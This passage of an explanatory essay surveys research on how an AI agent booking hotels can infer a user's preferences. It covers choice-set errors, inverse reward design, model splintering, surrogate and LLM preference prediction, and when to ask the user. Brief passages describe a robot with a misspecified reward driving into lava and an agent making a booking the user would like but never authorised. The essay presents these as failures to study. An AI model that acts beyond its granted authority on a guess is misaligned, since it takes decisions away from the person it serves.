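In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this problem by asking people to choose paths around an obstacle on a grid. In a group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw two more paths on the right, much like the first, and 41% went left. Luce's rule predicted 23%. The researchers' own model, which gives an option less weight if many similar ones surround it, predicted 47.5%. That did not differ significantly from the observed 41%, but with only 37 people, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

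The model measures similarity automatically from the features of each path. An agent comparing hotels would have to decide which features to include. Two hotels on the same street, only one of which has a pool, are nearly the same to someone who cares about location, but not to someone who wants a pool.

The assumption behind Luce's rule also affects how companies train chatbots. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between responses and a model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave such a model choices among four answers, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's style, the model could learn to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

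This happens because the majority splits its choices among three similar answers. If 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and choose evenly among its three answers, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. Xu and colleagues found that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which compares only two answers at a time. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives more cases in which near copies mislead standard training methods, and connects them to independence of clones, a property studied in voting theory.

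### Which hotels did Ana see?

Luce's formula has the whole choice set in the denominator, so an agent can't use it without knowing, or guessing, what the person was choosing from. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the formula to many kinds of human behaviour. Robotics researchers call a utility function a *reward function*, usually written r. The probability that someone with reward function r makes choice c from a set C is:

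P(c given r and C) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) for every c′ in C)

Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot, for instance, as a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person disliked what it was about to do. When someone demonstrates a task, the choice set is every way they could have done it. The robot never sees this set and has to assume one, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong preferences.

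*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this error, in which an observer misreads a choice because they are wrong about which options the chooser was considering. In the paper's example, a shop sells a cheap, plain packet of peanuts and an expensive, flashy one with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

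Ana's agent could make this mistake with D and F, which were not available when she made her list. Suppose w is really $5 a minute. The agent finds D and F in its database and assumes that she saw them and still preferred A. On that assumption, w must be above $7.14 because she preferred A to F, and below $10 because she preferred A to D. The agent takes the midpoint, about $8.57, and books D. But at $5 a minute, D is $25 worse for her than F.

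Suppose the agent goes further and assumes that she liked the missing hotels less than C. Preferring C to D requires w to be below $2.96, but preferring A to B requires it to be above $3. No value of w satisfies both, which should make the agent suspect that one of its assumptions is wrong. The milder version of the mistake is more dangerous because it produces a plausible answer.

Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this error in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot how to cross a grid with a goal and some lava. The robot inferred her reward function twice, once from the set of routes she could actually have shown and once from a wrong set. *Regret* is usually the gap between the best available result and the result obtained, but here the researchers compared the robot's result with the one it would have obtained using the right set. Regret can therefore be negative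 if the wrong set happened to lead to a better route.

They sorted the errors by whether the person could have shown the best route in either set, and by how the robot's assumed set differed from hers. Each class had 24 cases, six pairs of sets on each of four grids.

| Class | Could she show the best route? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out routes she had | 0.04 |
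| A2 | Yes | Adds routes she lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds routes she lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often didn't change what the robot did. Class B3 was by far the worst, but a single case with a regret of about 24.7 accounts for half of its mean.

In B3, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one case, she could show only two long routes through lava and picked the slightly less bad one. The robot assumed she could also have chosen shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she liked lava and long routes. Similarly, Ana might once have paid $250 for a hotel 40 minutes from a meeting because the only other free room cost more and was farther away. An agent that assumed A and B had rooms that night might infer that she prefers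 expensive hotels far from her meetings.

Systematic errors can also cause harm. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This mistake led to a regret of 0.666, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

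Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first. The expected regret is then zero, because the robot sees the same choice either way and the loss from one mistake offsets the gain from the other. This is why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

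Ana's agent can't count on this symmetry. A booking program that can see every hotel in town is much more likely to overestimate how many she saw than to underestimate it. She might also have chosen differently if she had seen the rest.

The researchers suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set, because that makes the worst kind of error less likely. Their evidence comes from simple grids and mostly random sets, with no human participants. Assuming a large set also still led Ana's agent to book D. The agent doesn't have to guess if it can keep a record of what Ana saw. A saved search page, for example, would show that D and F weren't on it.

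Mistaken beliefs are a separate problem. Ana may have seen the right hotels but thought B was 25 minutes from the meeting when it is 15. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) reports some encouraging results for such cases. In one example, two people have the same goal but different beliefs about their environment, and a method that models those beliefs recovers the same goal from each person's choices.

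### Reading an instruction in its context

Sometimes a principal gives an instruction instead of a ranking. Suppose Ana looked at A, B and C and told the agent to "book the closest hotel". Taken literally, the instruction now means D, whatever it costs. But she may have said "closest" only because it was an easy way to pick out A.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on both surfaces, but she doesn't think to mention lava. If the robot encounters lava, it has no reason to avoid it and may drive straight in.

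Their solution is to treat the stated reward function as evidence of what Alice wants rather than as a definition of it. They assume that she is more likely to write a particular function if it would lead to good results in the situations she had in mind:

P(stated goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of what the robot would do under that goal in those situations)

The robot infers what goals Alice might really have. Her test ground had no lava, so penalizing lava would have made no difference there. A goal that penalizes lava is therefore as plausible as one that ignores it.

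When Ana gave the instruction "book the closest hotel", it led to A. That was a good instruction for anyone with a w above $3, so the agent learns roughly what it would have learned from her ranking. The agent can rule out G but can't choose between D and F.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because someone who meant "all" would have said so. The inference depends on what the speaker knows. If she has seen only half the apples, she may not be implying anything about the rest, just as Ana wasn't implying anything about D.

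In the main experiments, the robot chose the route that did best under the worst plausible goal. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated goal literally, including in a harder test where it had only raw sensor readings instead of a lava detector. Both robots did worse when Alice had defined her goal using an imperfect terrain classifier. All the experiments were simulations on small maps with randomly chosen or preset goals. The researchers left tests with human designers for later.

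They acknowledge that a cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. A cautious robot's choice can also depend on what it compares each option against. Suppose Ana's agent thinks w could be anything from $3 to $12 a minute. If it adds the cost of walking to the price of the room, D costs her at most $236 and F at most $274, so a cautious agent books D. If it instead compares each hotel with the other, the most she could lose by not having the other one is $43 with D and $38 with F, so a cautious agent books F.

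The robot also can't infer a goal that isn't among those it considers. An agent that considers only price and distance will never conclude that Ana wanted a quiet room.

Later papers extend the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that people state goals that work in the training situation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer state a separate goal for each situation and then combines them. Ana could tell her agent to book the closest hotel for meetings and the cheapest for holidays, without finding one rule for both. This second approach assumes that each goal depends only on what she wants and the situation it was meant for, so it could go wrong if she copied one instruction from another.

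*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related assumption that, given the designer's real preferences, the stated goal provides no further information about the environment. This is reasonable if Ana wrote her list without knowing which hotels would fill up, but wrong if she had heard that A was nearly full and ranked B with special care.

### When the old terms stop making sense

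The agent's estimate of w is useful only if "walking time to the meeting" still has a definite meaning. Suppose the organisers split the meeting between two venues, with mornings at the old one and afternoons at a new one across town. A is 5 minutes from the old venue and 40 from the new one, while B is 15 minutes from each.

If the agent counts only the walk to the morning session, A still beats B. If it averages the two walks, A is 22.5 minutes away and B is 15, so B is both closer and cheaper. The two measures were the same for every hotel when there was only one venue, so Ana never had a reason to say which she meant.

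de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave a general description of this problem. An *ontology* is the set of things and states that an agent uses to describe the world. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its old goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. He imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum theory that doesn't mention atoms, it has to work out what its goal means in the new theory.

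De Blanc proposes matching each state in the new ontology with one or more states in the old one, then giving it their utility. He looks for the match that best preserves the agent's predictions about what it will see and what will happen when it acts.

De Blanc tried this on a simple example. An agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it thinks has four positions. It can see when it is at either end but can't tell the middle positions apart. It then learns that there are really five positions. De Blanc's program matched the old ends with the new ones, and matched the new center position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about a half. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end, which is the most natural answer. De Blanc thought stopping one step short of the end was also just about plausible, since the corridor was longer than expected.

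He described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large ontologies. Even in this small example, the program found several solutions, and he reported the best of ten attempts. The method also uses only the structure of the two ontologies, not the reason someone had the goal. This was enough for the corridor because the right end looked the same before and after. For the split meeting, the agent would need to know why Ana wanted a short walk. If she dislikes getting up early, the morning walk matters most, but if she has a bad knee, the total distance does.

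Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues study a wider version of this problem, which they call *model splintering*, where conditions change so much that old concepts and definitions no longer work. Franklin and colleagues give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. This definition worked well while a stopped heart always meant permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain. Today a patient can have a heart transplant and be walking the next day, but a police robot using the old definition would still arrest the surgeon.

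De Blanc's crisis starts when an agent adopts a new description of the world, but splintering can also happen because the world itself changes, which is the more likely cause for Ana's agent.

Franklin and colleagues argue that an agent should extend the old concept to the new situation in a way that preserves as much of its meaning as possible. One objection is that this doesn't settle which part of the meaning to preserve. Both measures of Ana's walk preserve part of it, but the agent would recommend a different hotel depending on which measure it used.

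Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a method for handling such ambiguity. Their program looked at new levels of the game, where the coin could be anywhere, and produced two explanations for the points it had earned in training. One was that it had reached the coin, and the other that it had reached the right end of the level. They compared four programs:

| Program | Levels in which it reached the coin |
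|---|---|
| Moves right with no training | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both explanations | 65.42% |
| Asks a person which explanation is right | 71.70% |

Asking the person a single question produced the best result, but the program that pursued both explanations also did better than standard training. The evidence is limited to one game, the method is proprietary, and two of the five researchers, including Armstrong, work for Aligned AI. The programs also explored new levels before the test, which an agent booking the last room in town can't do.

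Ana's agent could use the same approach without any special software. It can list the plausible meanings of her old preference and see which hotel each one favours. If one hotel is both the cheapest and the closest to both venues, the agent doesn't need to know whether she cared about price or distance.

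## How accurately can one party predict another's preferences?

When none of the options Ana ranked are left, her agent has to predict what she would choose among D, F and G. Researchers have tested similar predictions by asking people a question, hiding their answers and seeing how often another person or a program can guess them. Many of these studies concern relatives who make medical decisions for patients.

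### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors in most US states turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who should choose as the patient would have. An unconscious patient can't confirm that the surrogate chose correctly, so researchers use hypothetical cases. Patients say which treatments they would want if, for example, a stroke had left them in a coma, and their surrogates independently guess those answers.

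Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 such studies. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted the patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the 95% confidence interval was 63% to 72%, and surrogates were more accurate on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than on those about dementia (58%). Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and doctors were less accurate than either.

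A simple rule predicted patients' preferences about as accurately as their surrogates did. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where Shalowitz and colleagues could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The rule was based on what most Americans say they want and used no information about the individual patient.

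A surrogate can also score well because almost everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

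Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. Kappa was only 0.18 for the clot-dissolving drug. In a scenario about joining a clinical trial, it was −0.02, so people who knew the patient personally predicted the patient's choice no better than chance.

The 2006 review found that discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research suggesting that such talks only make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. Two older studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found the opposite. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient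 discuss their values with a researcher were more accurate than those who had not.

The 1994 result could mean only that couples who talk about such things know each other better anyway. The 1997 result is harder to dismiss, and a conversation may help when it is recent and close to the decision. A chat with Ana about what she likes in a hotel may therefore be less useful to her agent than it seems, unless it covers the kind of choice that later comes up.

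### Predicting patients' wishes from data

Several groups have tried to predict what patients would want more accurately than relatives do, using a program called a *patient preference predictor*. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data that medical records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The best was right 70.6% of the time, close to the 68% for surrogates, although a single question about resuscitation is a narrower test.

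In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 28 choices a patient had made between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. GPT-4 then predicted 20 more choices by the same patient and was right 70.5% of the time. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%, hardly better than a coin toss.

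The same team reported better results for kidney transplants in 2026. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice between two kidneys with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. Since one example was enough for most of that accuracy, much of it probably came from knowing what patients in general prefer. Both studies used synthetic patients, whose answers came from a statistical model fitted to real patients, and real people may be less consistent.

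Language models don't always make good use of examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested them on people's views about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's choices barely improved their predictions of the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when the task allowed for indecision, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to extract. If Ana's agent has 20 of her past bookings, it might do better to estimate what she pays for a shorter walk, as in the previous section, than to ask a language model to guess from the bookings.

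### Policy proposals and simulated interviewees

Two studies from 2024 drew attention to the idea of predicting a person's opinions with a language model. One of them, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo), used data from a website where 267 Brazilians had compared pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election.

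The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and facts about them such as age, education and political orientation. The models predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis that includes the study, reports that the best model was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%. The baseline was a "bundle rule", under which left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants picked one of Lula's proposals over one that wasn't his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%.

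The models predicted the judgments of new people, but they already had other participants' judgments of the same proposals. This is like predicting whether Ana would like hotel F from what similar travellers thought of it. Predicting her view of a hotel that nobody has rated would be harder, and the study didn't test that.

In the other study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their political views. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The team first used GPT-4o, but the figures below come from a later repeat with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Several of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.

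The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Given only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4% of people's answers, little better than the 59.3% matched by giving everyone the sample's most common answer. It matched 69.4% when given the interview, and 72.8% when also given the person's answers to other survey questions.

### How often do people agree with themselves?

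When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later, the participants repeated only 79.5% of their answers on average. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may have misread a question or never had a firm opinion. A program that matched 79.5% of the first answers would have predicted them as well as the participants' own later answers did.

Researchers often divide a program's accuracy by this figure, called *test-retest consistency*. The 2024 version of the interview study became known for the resulting 85%, which people sometimes quote as if the simulations got 85% of the answers right. Dividing avoids penalizing a program for people's inconsistency, but it also makes weak predictors look good. The table shows this for the newer results. It also shows how far each method closes the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most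 common answer and people's own consistency.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

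A score of 75% in the third column therefore requires no knowledge of the individual. The last column is a better guide to what the program has learned about each person.

A predictor can be more accurate than a person's test-retest consistency, which is often called a ceiling. Suppose Ana would choose F on nine days out of ten and D on the other. If someone asks her on two separate days, her answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an agent that always predicts F is right 90% of the time. The agent does better because it ignores her occasional lapses.

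Two weeks is also a short time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of patients' wishes about end-of-life care, which found that most people's wishes stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. A predictor that perfectly reproduced what those patients first said would be wrong about what they wanted later.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about one person to answer questions as that person would. The largest test of twins so far produced weak results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other matters. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share a news article or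 apply for a job.

They scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too.

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
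|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| A language model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| A language model given over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographic facts might predict 3 for both people, while twins also given the answers might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

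Neither measure quite fits Ana's agent, which has to compare different hotels for one person. Correlation compares different people's answers to one question. A twin that couldn't tell Ana from other travellers would still pick the right hotel if nearly everyone preferred F, but it would pick the wrong one whenever her tastes were unusual.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about predicting personality from people's writing. Average errors were often small because the models' predictions stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 showed the clearest signs of having captured differences between individuals, but only on some traits.

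Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report more encouraging results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 questions whose answers the twins had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8%, on the same kind of closeness score that Peng and colleagues used, and the best correlation was 0.59. The models did better with a person's raw answers than with a written summary, at least when they had all the available information. This is a reason for Ana's agent to keep her actual bookings as well as a note such as "likes quiet, central hotels".

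Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations resembled the individual or just a typical respondent. Simulations given only demographic facts matched a generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. For simulations given the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%.

The results may differ from those of the earlier twins because Peng and colleagues' questions were less closely related to the information the twins had. Better models may also explain part of the difference, since most of the earlier twins ran on GPT-4.1, but this seems less likely because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and saw no real improvement.

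### Familiar choices and distant ones

The kidney transplants in the 2026 study all differed in the same three ways: how long the kidney would work normally, how long it would work poorly and how long the patient would wait. Once GPT-4 had information about how someone weighed these, the next pair was the same problem with different numbers. The German panel's questions were also closely related, since a person's answers about work and family help a lot in predicting their answers to other questions on those subjects. The new studies by Peng and colleagues covered topics ranging from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, and the 500 original questions were not designed to cover these.

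In the interview study, a person's transcript contained an explicit answer to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Park and colleagues caution that an interview about fashion would help little in predicting someone's exercise habits.

They also had participants play five economic games for real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographic facts and 0.28 for guessing the average choice every time. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. The simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most money, which people often don't do. These games test generosity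 and trust, so they are weak evidence about hotel choices, but the results are a reason not to assume that someone who can predict Ana's opinions can also predict what she does.

Ana's options D, F and G are fairly similar to her old ones, differing mainly in price and distance. A sleeper train or a room in a colleague's flat would be much less similar, and she may not have a preference about those until someone asks. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this among 12 people customizing software.

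*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that language models tend to overestimate how much people would pay, especially when the options include expensive ones or the model is asked to play a business traveller. Telling the models that the person had previously preferred cheaper options brought their estimates closer to human ones. An agent booking a hotel for Ana's business trip could easily make this mistake and choose D at $200 over F at $130.

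### One person or a group

An agent for a large group can tolerate more errors about individuals, because some of the errors cancel out. In the Brazilian study, the choices of a random 5% of participants explained only about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity among the whole group. Adding a language model's predictions of the other participants' choices raised this to about 75%. The benefit was much smaller when the sample included 25% of participants.

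Averaging the answers of many digital twins does not cancel out the errors they share. Peng and colleagues found, for example, that twins were more comfortable with algorithms that screen job applicants than their human counterparts were. They estimated that the average answer from all the twins was about as accurate as the average from ten real people, so a board of five would do better to ask its members.

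Predictions are also better for some people than for others. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and Gudiño-Rosero reports higher accuracy for liberal and university-educated Brazilians. Part of the difference may arise because some people answer less consistently than others. In the interview study, accuracy with the fullest information varied by 5.2 percentage points between political groups, and so did the groups' consistency with their own answers. Still, an agent that averages 75% accuracy across its users could be much less accurate for Ana.

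### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Two predictors with the same accuracy can do different amounts of harm. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would want resuscitation and 20 would not. A program that predicts "yes" for everyone is 80% accurate, and all 20 errors would lead to treatment the patient would have refused. A program that makes ten errors of each kind is also 80% accurate, but ten patients who would want resuscitation would not get it. Which program is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, which accuracy does not measure.

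Some errors do little harm. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted cancer patients' choices better when the treatments differed more noticeably. If Ana would be almost equally happy with D and F, an agent will often guess wrong between them, but she loses little when it does. A less accurate agent could therefore serve her better than a more accurate one if most of its mistakes were of this kind. A prediction can also be too faithful. The twins built by Peng and colleagues failed to reproduce the decoy effect, which counted against them as imitations of people, but Ana might prefer an agent that didn't copy her weakness for decoys.

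An agent also needs to identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, so that it can check those bookings with Ana. In the kidney transplant study, GPT-4's average confidence with five examples was about 79%, close to its accuracy of 80%. But these averages don't show whether the model was right more often when its confidence was higher.

People also may not want their preferences predicted, even accurately. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes a common objection to early patient preference predictors, that treatment should follow a patient's own values, not statistics about people of the same age or race. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose to address this objection by training a language model on material from the individual patient. They argue that critics should compare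 such a model with relatives, who also make mistakes and often find the decision very stressful. They leave open how accurate the model would have to be before patients and families would use it.

Families and patients may want different things from a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea, but many thought surrogates should decide how to use the prediction, even if that meant departing from the patient's preferences. The other five said they would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. Earlier research had found strong support for predictors among patients.

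Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted such a predictor in routine care by October 2025, 18 years after researchers first proposed them. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to their accuracy. Developers have tried to describe what a patient wants in general, but doctors and families need help making a particular decision together at a particular moment.

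Ana may have similar reservations. She might let an agent choose F because she has often booked cheap hotels within walking distance, but object if it chose F because people of her age and income usually do, even if the second method was right more often. Unlike an unconscious patient, she can tell the agent which kinds of prediction she accepts and, afterwards, whether it was right.

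## When must the agent ask again?

An agent should ask when the *value of information* outweighs the interruption to the principal and the delay in waiting for a reply. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns the answer before acting.

Ana's agent can work this out for D and F. D costs $70 more than F but saves nine minutes of walking. Her old ranking showed only that w, the dollar value she puts on saving a minute of walking, is above $3. Suppose the agent also assumes that w is equally likely to be anywhere between $3 and $10.

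The average w is then $6.50, and at that value F is better by $11.50 (70 − 9 × 6.50). Booking F is a mistake only if w is above about $7.78. There is a 32% chance of that, and the mistake would cost Ana $10 on average, so a perfect answer is worth about $3.17 to her. If getting a message would bother her more than losing $3.17, the agent should book F without asking.

For a stay involving ten times as much money and walking, the same answer is worth about $31.75, and sending a message is probably worthwhile. The agent is 68% sure of F in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would give the same result for both. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed confidence thresholds because they need adjusting for every task. Their agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires from the user.

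The gain from asking also depends on which question the agent asks. Asking Ana whether a minute is worth more than $5 to her gains nothing, because F is the better bet after either answer. Asking whether it is worth more than $6.50 gains about $2.13. Asking "D or F?" gains the full $3.17, if she knows which she prefers.

These figures again depend on the range the agent assumed for w. If w could be anything up to $20, D would be the better guess and the principal's answer would be worth about $6.

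A fact can matter to the principal and still not be worth asking about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give planning problems to AI agents whose records are incomplete or out of date. In one problem, the agent must choose the most profitable candy blend. Correcting the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best blend. A $10 city tax on every hotel room would likewise cost Ana money without affecting her choice.

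The answer to one question can also affect whether the agent needs to ask another. If only D serves breakfast, the agent needn't ask about it when w is $3, because breakfast would have to be worth more than $43 to Ana to change the choice. When w is $7, breakfast would only have to be worth more than $7.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) turned this reasoning into thresholds for a program called LookOut. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open her calendar, ask whether to open it, or do nothing. Each response had one value if she wanted to schedule a meeting and another if she didn't, and LookOut picked the response with the highest expected value.

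The same method works for booking F. Suppose the outcomes have these values to Ana, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| Agent's response | She wants F | She doesn't want F |
|---|---|---|
| Book F | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability that she wants F, then on average booking F is worth p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2p, and doing nothing is worth 0.8 − 0.5p. The agent should therefore do nothing if p is below 14%, ask if p is between 14% and 88%, and book F if p is higher.

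The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If Ana is giving a talk and a message would lower the value of asking by another 0.1 either way, the agent should ask only when p is between 29% and 75%. If F offers free cancellation, so an unwanted booking is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the agent can book once p passes 67%. Horvitz notes that the threshold for acting should be higher when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action disturbs her more. It should be lower when she is in a hurry, because doing nothing is worse for her.

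Horvitz also recommends doing less when uncertain, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user do the rest. An agent unsure about D and F could send Ana both booking pages, so she can finish with one tap.

### Choosing questions without probabilities

The agent may have no good reason to treat every value of w as equally likely, but it can still compare the largest regret each hotel could cause. F's is $20, which occurs if w is $10, and D's is $43, which occurs if w is $3, so F is the more cautious choice.

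In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use this measure to decide what to ask. Their program finds the option with the smallest maximum regret. It stops if that regret is acceptable or if reducing it isn't worth another question. Otherwise it asks a question, uses the answer to narrow the range of possible preferences, and repeats the calculation.

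The best questions were about the option the program would currently choose and the alternative that might make the user most regret that choice. For Ana those are F and D. A strategy that always asked about whatever was most uncertain did much worse, partly because it asked about products that didn't exist. An agent would make the same mistake if it asked Ana how much she would have enjoyed A's breakfast, now that A is full.

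In a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown quantities, the best strategy cut the largest possible regret from about 18% of the best result's value to under 2% in 80 questions. The simulated users answered every question accurately. Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, and Boutilier and colleagues suggest their method for higher-stakes decisions.

One objection is that this approach gives an unlikely value of w as much influence as a likely one. The researchers reply that good probabilities are often hard to get, and that clients want a guaranteed limit on their losses. They also acknowledge that the method can violate the principle of irrelevant alternatives, so losing one option may change the agent's choice between two others. This is a problem when options keep disappearing, so the agent should use probabilities where it has reasonable ones, such as those from Ana's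 past bookings.

### A good guess is not permission

Both methods treat a booking that Ana would like as a success, even if the agent had no authority to make it.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied this difference using 270 made-up purchases of clothes and hotel rooms, based on real customers' reviews. For each customer they started with an ideal offer and then made it worse in various ways. They varied four factors:

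- whether the product information settled the customer's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough
- whether the customer could reverse the purchase
- how the price compared with the customer's own limit
- whether the offer might soon sell out

Some versions also made the product a poor match for the customer's taste.

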